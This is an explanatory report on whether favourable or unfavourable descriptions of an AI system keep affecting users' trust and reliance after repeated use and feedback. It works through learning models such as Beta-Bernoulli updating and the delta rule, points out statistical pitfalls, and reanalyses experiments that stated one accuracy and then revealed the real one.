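# Whether framing effects on trust in AI survive repeated use and performance feedback

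## What is meant by a framing effect, trust and persistence

People usually hear something about an AI system before they use it. A vendor quotes a success rate, a manager recommends it as the best tool, or the opening page names a model the user has read about. Users who get a favourable description tend to report more trust than users who get an unfavourable one, even when the system is the same. Researchers have measured these differences with alarms, driving aids, simple classifiers and, more recently, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Whether the differences last as users gain experience with the system is a separate question.

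Suppose two clerks check invoices with the same program, which labels each invoice genuine or fraudulent and is right 80% of the time. One clerk has heard that the program is excellent and right 95% of the time. The other has heard that it is poor and right only 60% of the time. On the first morning, the first clerk accepts nearly every label and the second rechecks most of them. After each invoice, an auditor tells both clerks whether the program was right. After 100 invoices, each clerk has seen it be right about 80 times and wrong about 20. How much should the clerks still differ in how often they accept its labels?

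Two clerks who judged the program only by its record would stop relying on the description and would agree with each other. But the description may also have been evidence, since whoever gave it presumably knew something about the program. A clerk who treats it as evidence will keep giving it some weight, and models of learning give a formula for how quickly that weight should shrink. People may also respond less systematically. The first clerk might dismiss the early mistakes as bad luck, or might feel misled and end up trusting the program less than the second clerk does.

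### Framing

In this line of research, framing is what users hear or see about a system before they use it, while the system itself stays the same. The description can concern the system's role, expertise, accuracy or model name, or how humanlike it is. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for an experiment that gave the same language models different descriptions. When the description is a success rate, as with the clerks, that rate is the stated accuracy. The rate users then see for themselves is the observed accuracy.

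Psychologists also use "framing effect" more narrowly, to mean the effect of wording the same fact as a gain or as a loss. A program that is right nine times in ten is also wrong one time in ten, and people may respond more favourably to the first wording although both carry the same information. The clerks' case is different because 95% and 60% cannot both be true of the program, and experience can show such a claim to be false. Results on how long the effect of gain-or-loss wording lasts would not answer the question about the clerks, because experience cannot refute one of two equivalent wordings and support the other.

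### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as guiding reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, a definition quoted in *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021).

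Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists behavioural measures, such as how often people agree with the system or comply with its advice, how long they take to decide, and whether they delegate the decision altogether.

Trust and reliance often change together, but either can change without the other. Suppose the program makes more errors than usual one week, and the first clerk's trust drops from 80 to 55 on a 100-point scale. With three hundred invoices to clear by Friday, the clerk may still accept its labels at the same rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that a person can think little of a system and still have to rely on it. The second clerk may come to trust the program more but rely on it no more than before, because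 a company rule requires a manual check of every invoice.

Some recent evidence, though not strong, also suggests that trust and reliance can differ. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a think-aloud and interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they faced social barriers to asking a person. Interviews can show that this happens, but they can hardly show how often. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, compared six studies and concluded that falls in reported trust do not consistently bring matching falls in reliance. Only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so the review has very little evidence on this point.

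Reliance is also hard to measure. A clerk who agrees with 85% of the program's labels may be following it, or may be good at spotting fraud and reach the same answers unaided. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis caution against using agreement alone to judge how advice influenced people. Studies can avoid this problem by asking for the user's own answer before showing the system's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs of everyday conversations are also limited, because they show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

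A difference in trust caused by framing could disappear from people's questionnaire answers but persist in their behaviour, or the reverse, so a study that measures only one cannot show whether the effect persists in the other.

### The layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the sources of variation in trust into layers, a scheme that much of the later work uses.

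*Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Culture, age and personality influence it. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances. In the driving examples in *Trust in automated vehicles*, a driver may trust the car on a clear road but not while overtaking or in bad weather, and the driver's self-confidence also matters. *Learned trust* concerns one system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it by when the learning happens. Initial learned trust comes from what a person knows before first using the system, including its reputation and hearsay. Dynamic learned trust forms during use, as the person watches the system perform.

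Framing affects initial learned trust, while the auditor's verdicts affect dynamic learned trust. The question in the clerks' case is therefore how much of the initial learned trust persists in the dynamic learned trust.

In a 2020 survey, reported in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (2023), Cui, Tu and Itoh measured initial learned trust almost in isolation. They asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine fully self-driving cars from nine existing car makers. No such car was on sale, so nobody could have learned from using one. Trust in the imagined car still differed by brand, and it rose with trust in the maker (a standardised coefficient of 0.65, where 1 would be a very close link).

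Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Merritt and Ilgen with an automatic weapons detector, in which people with higher initial trust still had higher trust after using it. A lasting first impression could explain this correlation, but so could dispositional trust, since someone with a strong disposition to trust will score high before use and probably after it, whatever description they got. Miller and colleagues studied such links between a person's general propensity to trust and their trust in a particular robot, using a household robot that approached each participant twice. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers have to assign it at random, so that trusting and suspicious people are spread about equally across both groups.

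The situational layer of trust needs a similar precaution. If the early invoices are easy and the late ones are hard, trust may change because the work became harder.

### Four possible outcomes

Now suppose each group has many clerks, and the groups' average trust scores are 80 and 50 after the description but before any use. The invented figures below show what those averages might be after a hundred invoices.

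| Outcome | Told "excellent": before → after | Told "poor": before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 80 → 75 | 50 → 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial convergence | 80 → 70 | 50 → 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Full convergence | 80 → 65 | 50 → 65 | 30 | 0 |
| Reversal | 80 → 55 | 50 → 65 | 30 | −10 |

Persistence, strictly defined, is any difference in trust that remains after both groups have had the same experience, so the 10 points left under partial convergence also count. The top row shows the extreme case, in which both groups lose trust but the gap between them stays the same. In a reversal, the group given the better description ends up with less trust than the other group, for instance because its members expected few mistakes and were disappointed by the ones they saw.

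Convergence means only that the groups have reached a similar level of trust. That level could still be too high or too low for a program that is right 80% of the time. The literature uses a separate term, calibration, for how well trust matches actual performance.

Averages can also hide differences between people. If a gap shrinks from 30 to 15, every clerk may have changed their mind halfway, or half the clerks may have changed their minds completely and the rest not at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates whether a person's reported belief changes from how much it changes, and examines how both relate to delegation.

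A description may also have a lasting effect that no row of the table covers. Two groups can report equal trust after a hundred invoices and still react differently to the next mistake. Error tolerance is how little trust or reliance falls after a failure, and studies need to measure it separately from the level of trust.

### Uses, elapsed time and feedback

"Experience with the system" covers the number of uses, elapsed time and performance feedback, which can vary independently. Someone can process a hundred invoices in a single day or over a whole quarter, and over a quarter people forget what they heard at the start, talk to colleagues and read the news. Performance feedback is information about whether the system was right. It may come after each case, late, as a summary, or never.

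Feedback needs to be defined separately from repeated use, because people can use an AI repeatedly without learning whether it was right. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied what 418 people in Britain learned about an AI classifier of skin lesions beforehand, and separately varied how well it performed on the 15 cases each person then judged. Participants saw the classifier's score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that drove the result, but not the true diagnoses. Over the 15 cases, their trust did not come to match the classifier's performance any better. A layperson looking at a mole has little means of telling whether the classifier got it right, so participants received very little feedback, and the result doesn't show that they ignored evidence. A user who asks a language model for a cover letter gets more feedback,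 because the user can read the letter and judge it.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) tracked the reported trust of 53 people through successive trials of a visual search task over several weeks, with several types of delayed feedback. In such a design, the number of uses and the time elapsed increase together. If trust ends up different from trust in a one-day experiment, the comparison alone cannot show whether repetition, elapsed time or feedback caused the difference.

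### How to test whether a framing effect declines

Both groups must have the same experience, and the simplest way to ensure this is to show everyone the same cases with the same successes and failures. Otherwise chance alone can produce quite different histories, which adds noise. Over ten invoices, a program that is right 80% of the time will fairly often get only six right, and fairly often all ten. A worse problem arises when the description itself changes what people see afterwards. If the clerks learned whether a label was right only when they had accepted it, the clerk with the poor opinion of the program would accept fewer labels, see less of its record, and have less reason to change that opinion.

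Researchers must also measure trust in both groups with the same instrument, once after the description but before use, and again after use. Without the first measurement, they can't tell how large the initial gap was. The scale needs room at both ends, because if a very good system pushes everyone close to the maximum score, the measured gap will shrink whether or not opinions have converged.

Then comes the analysis. Write F for the average trust of the group with the favourable description and U for that of the group with the unfavourable one, with 0 for before use and 1 for after. The decline in the framing effect is

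(F₀ − U₀) − (F₁ − U₁).

This quantity, which statisticians call the interaction between group and time, is the one to estimate and test. Testing each group's change separately does not show whether the groups converge. In the top row of the table, the favourable group loses 5 points, perhaps a significant change, but the groups do not converge at all. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* found the same mistake in medical trials that reported changes within each group when they should have compared the changes between groups.

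A more common mistake is to test the gap early and again late, and to conclude that the framing effect wore off because only the early gap is statistically significant. Suppose the early gap is 10 points and the late gap is 7, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 4. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, is about 0.01 for the early gap and 0.08 for the late one, so only the early gap is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap has dropped by 3 points. If the two measurements of the gap correlate at 0.5, as they might when the same people answer twice, the standard error of the drop is also 4. Its 95% confidence interval then runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the data are consistent with the gap having grown and with it having disappeared.

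Even a much larger gap between two p-values can mean little. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares p = 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which nearly all would dismiss. The corresponding estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which chance could easily produce.

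Published work often makes this mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a count of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those with a suitable design. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known case involving trust. In that experiment, the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a game of trust (p = 0.04) but not in a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that the hormone acts specifically on trust between people, without testing the difference between the two games.

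A late gap that is not statistically significant does not establish full convergence either. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the late gap runs from about −1 to 15 points, so it includes both zero and a gap 1.5 times the initial one. To show that a description no longer matters, a study needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any meaningful gap, which usually takes many more participants than detecting the initial effect.

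## What models of learning predict about how fast a description loses influence

A clerk who hears that a program is right 90% of the time, and then watches it work, has two kinds of evidence to combine. The simplest learning model, called the Beta-Bernoulli model, treats the description as a number of cases the clerk has already seen. It uses a Beta distribution to represent uncertainty about the program's success rate, and treats each case as a Bernoulli trial, an event that either succeeds or fails. The model follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and researchers often use it as a benchmark for how people should learn about a system's accuracy.

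### A description as a number of cases

Let p₀ be the accuracy the clerk first expects. Let S be the prior weight, meaning the number of observed cases that the description is worth in the clerk's belief. After c successes and f failures, the clerk's estimate of the program's accuracy is

(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

With p₀ = 0.9 and S = 10, the clerk starts as if they had already seen ten labels, nine of them right. If 15 of the next 20 labels are right, the estimate becomes (9 + 15)/30, or 80%. A colleague who heard 60% and gave that figure the same weight would reach (6 + 15)/30, or 70%, after the same 20 labels.

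The successes add the same amount to both estimates, so they cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Writing n for the number of cases seen, c + f, the remaining gap is

initial gap × S/(S + n).

The gap therefore shrinks to half its initial size after S cases, a third after 2S and a tenth after 9S. With S = 10, the average estimates for a program that is right 75% of the time are as follows.

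| Cases seen | Heard 90% | Heard 60% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 90 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 3 |

The gap between the two clerks' estimates depends only on how many cases they have seen, provided they have seen the same ones. If the first label is wrong, the estimates fall from 90% to 81.8% and from 60% to 54.5%. If it is right, they rise to 90.9% and 63.6%. Either way, the gap narrows from 30 points to 27.3, so successes close it as fast as failures do. After an error, the clerk with the higher expectation loses 8.2 points and the other loses 5.5. Ordinary learning therefore predicts a steeper fall in the favourable group, even without disappointment.

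The gap also never reaches zero. Shrinking it from 30 points to 3 takes 90 cases, and to 0.3 takes 990. Even a perfect learner would keep some trace of the description, so the practical question is how large S is. S should depend on where the description came from. An independent audit of several hundred invoices might justify an S in the hundreds, and a vendor's slogan an S close to zero. Experiments that state an accuracy and then reveal the real one allow rough estimates of S for actual users.

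Researchers can also estimate S by asking people what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In the model, the two answers always differ by 1/(S + 1). If someone starts at 90% and would move to 92% after a success but 72% after a failure, the difference is 0.2, so S is 4.

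### When recent cases count for more

The Beta-Bernoulli model gives the first case and the latest case equal weight, which makes sense if the program's accuracy never changes. If the vendor may have updated the program recently, old evidence should count for less, and so should the original description.

In the delta rule, a standard model in the psychology of learning, a person's estimate moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards each outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each case multiplies the weight of the starting belief by 1 − α, so after n cases the gap between two groups is the initial gap times (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.03, the gap halves about every 23 cases. In a Beta-Bernoulli model whose starting belief carries the weight of 23 cases (S = 23), the gap would also halve after 23 cases, but the next halving would take 46 more and the one after that another 92. After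 92 cases, an initial gap of 30 points shrinks to just under 2 points under the delta rule and to 6 under the Beta-Bernoulli model.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared these two rules with six others. They used data from three earlier experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each of 120 or 160 ships, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one rule, the Bayesian rule fitted best for at most 9% in any of the eight conditions. In seven of them the adviser's accuracy changed without warning, which would justify giving recent cases more weight, but the figure was only 4% even in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75%.

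A two-speed version of the delta rule did best overall. In it, a person keeps a slow and a fast running estimate, and reports the slow one unless the two are far apart, in which case they report the fast one. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the switch to the fast estimate came when the two differed by more than 30 points. With those numbers, two errors in a row would lower the reported estimates of clerks who start at 90% and 60% to 38% and 25%, and a single success would then raise them to 85% and 58%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 13, then widen to 27. A researcher who measured trust just after a run of errors could conclude that the description had lost most of its influence, when it had lost very little.

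These experiments measure how quickly people learned, not the effect of framing, because they did not compare groups given different descriptions. In the third experiment, all the students heard beforehand that the adviser's past accuracy was 90%, but their fitted starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%, depending on the condition. The accuracy people first expect, p₀, can evidently be lower than the accuracy they hear about, and assuming the two are equal when they differ will give a wrong estimate of how quickly people learned.

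Both rules count cases and ignore how much time passes. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models expectations about a system as a blend of remembered experiences, in which recent and frequent ones weigh more and all of them fade with time. The model doesn't cover descriptions. But if a description behaves like one more memory, a banner that repeats it every morning should keep it strong, and a month's holiday should weaken both the description and the memory of earlier cases, even though the user sees no new ones.

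### Why people may not follow these rules

People who anchor on a description move from it towards the evidence but stop short. *The Belief Update Gate* includes a formula for this, in which a person covers only a fraction a of the distance between p₀ and the Beta-Bernoulli estimate. If a is 0.5, at least half of the initial gap remains, however much experience the person has. With slow learning, the gap keeps shrinking towards zero. Someone who counts every case as half a case, for example, takes 20 cases to halve the gap instead of the 10 that S alone would imply. The two are hard to tell apart early on. After 10 cases, a 30-point gap would be 22.5 points with anchoring and 20 with half-weight cases. After 90 cases, it would be 16.5 points with anchoring and 5.5 with half-weight cases.

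*Biased interpretation.* The two clerks may interpret the same result differently. In *Product Experience Is Seductive*, an essay on consumers, Hoch (2002) argues that much of what people learn from using a product is ambiguous and that they often fail to notice this. He cites work by Boulding, Kalra and Staelin in which earlier beliefs changed how people interpreted new information, which Bayes' rule does not allow. Hoch also describes a study in which people learned about two brands one attribute at a time and distorted each new attribute in favour of the brand that was already ahead.

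Suppose the real success rate is 75%, and in every 20 results the clerk who heard 90% reads two errors as successes, while the clerk who heard 60% reads two successes as errors. They will perceive success rates of 85% and 65%. Seeing more cases will not correct this, because each clerk's estimate will settle on the rate that clerk perceives, but clearer feedback would. Ha and Hoch (1989), in *Ambiguity, Processing Strategy, and Advertising-Evidence Interactions*, found that advertising's effect on perceived quality depended heavily on how ambiguous the evidence was. On this account, a description should lose influence quickly when an auditor rules on every invoice, and slowly when users have to judge for themselves whether a summary or a piece of advice was good.

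A favourable description can also lead to disappointment, because it sets a standard that the system can fail to meet. Chang, writing about advertising and drawing on consumer research that includes a 1980 paper by Oliver, concludes that people rate a product lower the further their experience departs from what the advertisement led them to expect. Taken literally, this includes products that turn out better than advertised. In the clerks' case, experience differs from both descriptions by 15 points, so both clerks would mark the program down equally and the framing effect would not reverse.

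The framing effect can reverse only if trust depends on whether the program does better or worse than expected. Suppose trust equals the clerk's current estimate of the program's accuracy plus half the difference between the accuracy the clerk observed and the accuracy the clerk first expected. The clerk who heard 90% then loses 7.5 points of trust, and the clerk who heard 60% gains 7.5. Once the gap between their estimates falls below 15 points, which happens after ten cases, the clerk who heard 60% trusts the program more. Experiments with drivers have produced a reversal of this kind.

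A reversal could also occur without disappointment if the two groups give their descriptions different weights. Suppose a program gets 10 of 20 cases right. One group heard 95%, thought it was sales talk and gave it an S of 5. The other heard a more believable 85% and gave it an S of 50. The first group's estimate will be 59% and the second's 75%. To rule this out, a study would have to measure, before people use the system, how credible they find each description.

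Bad news may also carry more weight than good news. Kopalle and Lehmann, in *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality*, found in two computer-controlled shopping experiments that people discounted good news about a new product and accepted bad news more readily. If the program's errors count twice as much as its correct answers in the delta rule, the clerks' estimates still converge, but to about 60% for a program that is right 75% of the time. The description would lose its influence, but both clerks would be too pessimistic.

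*Neglect of the description.* People might also stop using what they heard once they have their own experience, which amounts to a very small S. Kopalle and Lehmann found that the quality shoppers observed changed their expectations more than the quality they saw advertised. Psychologists have also found a description-experience gap, a systematic difference between the choices people make when they read about risks and when they learn about the same risks by trying. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) set out to compare people who read how reliable phishing warnings were with people who found out by using them. Such a comparison can show whether the two sources lead to different levels of trust, but not how much weight a description keeps when the same person has both, as the clerks do.

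A small sample can lead users to trust their own experience over an accurate description. If a program is described correctly as right 95% of the time, about six in ten users will still see no error in their first ten cases. Users who then judge the program by that record instead of the description will expect too few errors as they keep using it.

All of these accounts assume that both clerks keep seeing results. But people avoid what has gone badly, and so never collect the evidence that might change their minds, a pattern Denrell and March named the hot stove effect. A bad description can have the same effect if clerks get feedback only on the labels they accept. In that case, feedback corrects excessive trust but not excessive distrust. Suppose clerks accept labels only if they expect at least 70% of them to be right. The clerk who heard 60% never accepts any, and so continues to expect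 60%. The clerk who heard 90% keeps using the program and finds out that 90% was too high.

The table shows what each account predicts after 90 cases with the same program, which is right 75% of the time. S is 1 where people neglect the description and 10 otherwise.

| Account | Heard 90% | Heard 60% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-Bernoulli learning | 76.5 | 73.5 | 3 |
| Anchoring, covering half the distance | 83.3 | 66.8 | 16.5 |
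| Biased interpretation of two results in 20 | 85.5 | 64.5 | 21 |
| Disappointment (trust score) | 69 | 81 | −12 |
| Neglect of the description | 75.2 | 74.8 | 0.3 |
| Hot stove effect | 76.5 | 60 | 16.5 |

Anchoring and the hot stove effect happen to leave the same gap here, so a researcher would need each group's average to tell which was at work. With anchoring, both groups stop short of the truth, whereas with the hot stove effect only the distrustful group does. Showing the distrustful clerk the program's record on the labels that clerk rejected would correct the hot stove effect but do little about anchoring.

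### Tests with AI users

Biswas and colleagues tested the Beta-Bernoulli model on 240 adults in the United States, who worked with what appeared to be a general-purpose AI assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning problems and 90% of questions about pictures. Everyone did ten trials of each task in random order, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. Because they saw the AI's answer whether or not they had used it, the hot stove effect could not arise.

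People revised their ratings in the right direction but by about half as much as the model prescribes. The slope relating actual changes to prescribed ones was 0.52, where 1 would mean full Bayesian learning. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers changed how they handled people whose hypothetical answers gave no usable S. How long a description's influence lasts depends on why people revise too little. If they anchor, half of the gap between groups given different descriptions would last indefinitely, whereas if they give each case half weight, the gap would take twice as long to halve but would still disappear. Ten trials per task are too few to tell these explanations apart, and Biswas and colleagues did not give different groups different descriptions.

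They did find that experience with one task affected expectations for the next. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers count this as an error because they think a rational user would start afresh. That standard seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks and skill at one may be some evidence of skill at another. Part of the link could also arise because some people are more trusting and give high ratings throughout. Because the task order was random, comparing people by the AI's accuracy on the earlier task avoids this problem. People's starting ratings were only about 5 points higher after a task on which the AI was right 90% of the time than after one on which it was right 30% of the time. So for someone who uses one language model for many jobs, earlier experience slightly shifts expectations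 for a new job, as a description of the model would.

People who rated the AI as more accurate were also more likely to let it answer. In the fitted model, the odds of doing so were about 1.7 times as high for people who believed it was 90% accurate as for people who believed it was 60% accurate. If beliefs differed by 3 points, the odds would differ by only about 5%. This is a correlation, but it suggests a framing effect on belief would have to stay fairly large to make much difference to reliance.

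*The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change after feedback. The slope was 0.494 across all trials (95% CI 0.405 to 0.586) and 0.949 among the ratings that did change (95% CI 0.831 to 1.081). These results alone do not show that people either ignore feedback completely or respond to it almost perfectly.

But a user can learn from a trial without changing their rating. Suppose a user with an S of 10 has seen ten cases and now believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. One more success should raise this estimate to about 81%, and a second to nearly 82%. If the user answers in multiples of five, the rating stays at 80 after both. A third success takes the estimate past 82.5%, and the rating jumps to 85. That 5-point change includes what the user learned from the two earlier successes, since the third alone justified a change of less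 than one point. Selecting only the ratings that changed therefore picks out unusually large movements, so the 0.949 probably overstates how fully people respond.

The rating scale's design can add to the problem. Strickland and colleagues discuss experiments in which the slider started at the person's previous answer, so the easiest response was to leave it there. Critics argue that this discouraged small changes and made beliefs appear to move in jumps. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50 before every rating, which removes the incentive to repeat the previous answer but may pull answers towards the middle.

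Some of the people whose ratings did not change probably had not learned much. Those who gave the same rating on all 30 trials of a task started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else (29.5 points, compared with 30.5). By the end of the task they were still 29.5 points away, while the others were 21.1 points away. Rounding to the nearest five or ten would probably not hide an improvement that large, but some people may have learned and been too bored to move the slider.

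The reanalysis also tried to match each person's sequence of ten ratings to a learning rule. "No change" fitted best for 35.5% of the sequences, a rule that treats good and bad news differently for 26.1%, biased interpretation for 4.9%, anchoring for 4.4% and the standard Bayesian rule for 0.9%. These shares are a weak guide to how people think, because the method often failed to identify the correct rule in simulated data. It identified the rule for good and bad news only 40% of the time, and several other rules less than 20% of the time.

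Expectations also mattered when people judged whether media were deepfakes, or fakes made with AI. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave online participants AI advice either during their decision or after a first judgement. The advice improved detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. By modelling the decisions, the researchers found that people's willingness to agree with the AI changed along with their trust in it, and that this trust depended on how capable they expected it to be. A description could therefore affect trust both by setting its starting level and by changing how far each later success or failure moves it. The Beta-Bernoulli model already implies some of the second effect, which is why the clerks' losses after the same error differed (8.2 and 5.5 points). To test whether expectations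 change people's reactions more than the model predicts, an experiment would need to assign descriptions at random and compare the measured falls in trust with the predicted ones.

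## Experiments that state an accuracy and then reveal the real one

Researchers can estimate how much a description affects trust by telling people different accuracies for the same system and then showing them how accurate it has been. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) did this in three experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Their system was a simple classifier that predicted whether someone would want a second date. It gave only a yes or a no, unlike a chatbot, which can also give reasons for its answer.

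### Predicting second dates

In the first experiment, 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether the dater in each of 40 real speed dates would want to see the other person again. Each case described the dater and gave ratings of the person the dater had just met. After answering, workers saw the model's prediction and could change their answer.

Yin and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to five groups. Four groups read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the daters in a large data set, and the fifth got no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on a test set of 500 daters. The four models made identical predictions for the 40 cases, so every worker saw the same advice. After 20 cases, a screen showed workers the model's accuracy so far (80%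 for everyone) and their own. They then did the other 20.

The researchers measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the model's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the worker changed to the model's answer, so it measures the model's influence better than agreement does. Workers also rated their trust from 1 to 10.

During the first 20 cases, workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The effect was modest. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, put agreement at about 75% without a figure and about 80% with a figure of 90% or 95%. After the feedback screen, stated accuracy still affected agreement (p = 0.009) and switching (p = 0.00001), but less than before. Offering some workers 10 cents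 for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

### How much of the gap remained

Yin and colleagues report the effect as the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation between workers is associated with the accuracy figure they heard. For switching, this share fell 77%, from 0.061 before the screen to 0.014 after it. That percentage overstates how much the gaps between groups shrank, because variance is calculated from squared distances. If every group's average moved halfway towards the overall average, the gaps between groups would halve, but the variance between them would fall by 75%.

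Cohen's f divides the spread of the group averages by the spread of individuals within groups, which avoids the squaring. If v is the share of variance explained, then f = √(v / (1 − v)). For switching, f fell from √(0.061/0.939), or 0.255, before the screen to √(0.014/0.986), or 0.119, after it, so about 47% of the gap remained.

In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the fraction of the gap that remains after 20 cases is r = S/(S + 20), so S = 20r/(1 − r). For switching, r is 0.47, which makes S about 18. The variances in the table come from Yin and colleagues' paper, and the other columns were calculated for this report.

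| Measure | Variance explained, before → after | Cohen's f, before → after | Gap remaining | Implied S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.061 → 0.014 | 0.255 → 0.119 | 47% | 18 |
| Agreement | 0.036 → 0.007 | 0.193 → 0.084 | 43% | 15 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 → 0.008 | 0.227 → 0.090 | 40% | 13 |

Yin and colleagues tested the effect in each half but did not test its decline from the first half to the second. The decline is too large to be due to chance. With almost 2,000 people, each f has a standard error of about 0.02, and the three drops in f range from 0.11 to 0.14.

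S is much less certain than the range from 13 to 18 suggests, because all three measures come from the same people. For switching, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8 to 38. Chance differences between groups add about 0.002 to each share of variance, and subtracting this lowers the three estimates to between 11 and 16. The conversion also assumes that individuals varied about as much after the screen as before it and that reliance rises in step with belief.

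Even so, the description had surprisingly little influence. Someone who took a test on 500 daters at face value would give it an S of 500, and 96% of the gap would remain after 20 more cases. The workers knew only that the data set was large, and they may have suspected that its daters differed from the ones they saw, which would be a sensible reason to discount the figure. But they may also have paid more attention to the newer number.

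### Comparing the model with oneself

Average agreement with the AI rose in every group, even among workers who were told it was 95% accurate and then saw it perform at 80%. Under the Beta-Bernoulli model, those workers should have started to rely on it less. The gap between groups narrowed because agreement rose more among workers who had been told a low accuracy or none.

This is probably because the screen also showed workers their own accuracy, which they had not known until then. Only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model. Someone who learns that they got 60% right while the model got 80% has a reason to defer to it more, even if they were first told that it was 95% accurate.

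Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons workers might have made. If workers had compared the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, reliance should have fallen in the groups told 90% or 95%, but it did not. The researchers then looked at 176 workers whose own accuracy was above the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but below 80%. If these workers had compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less, but switching rose, by 11 to 15 points among those told 60%. The remaining possibility was that workers compared their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy.

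This analysis was exploratory. All participants saw both numbers, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of learning about the model from the effect of learning about oneself. They also all saw the screen, so practice or tiredness could have caused some of the increase.

People who don't learn their own score may overrate themselves. He and colleagues asked 281 people to decide on ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group read that the system was 75% accurate, a second read the same figure with an analogy (such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast), and a third got no figure. The researchers detected no difference in reliance or trust between the groups. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, while participants' final answers were right 52% of the time. The researchers think participants overestimated their own skill and so saw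 little reason to defer to the system. A second study, with 248 people, compared three analogies and found no difference in reliance between them.

Overconfidence is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing. People may also already expect an undescribed system to be right about 75% of the time, so that hearing the figure changes nothing. That would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that workers who heard 60% or 70% behaved much like those who heard no figure. He and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect an effect size f of 0.25, which is about the largest effect Yin and colleagues found, with stated figures as far apart as 60% and 95%. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

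### After good and bad performance

Yin and colleagues' second experiment varied the model's actual accuracy. The 757 workers were told that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then worked on cases where it was right either 55% or 100% of the time. Before the feedback screen, the stated accuracy affected how often workers switched to the model's predictions at both levels of actual accuracy. The effect was still clear after the screen showed 100% (p = 0.000002), but the researchers could no longer detect it after the screen showed 55% (p = 0.5).

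The same people did both halves, so the test statistics behind these p-values give a rough idea of how much of the effect remained. By this calculation, which is also this report's own, about 90% of the gap in switching and agreement remained after perfect performance. After 55% accuracy, only 20 to 30% remained, which could be due to chance. The two versions used different cases, so this comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

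A fixed prior weight cannot produce this pattern. With S = 15, 43% of the gap would remain after 20 cases, whether the model got 11 or all 20 right.

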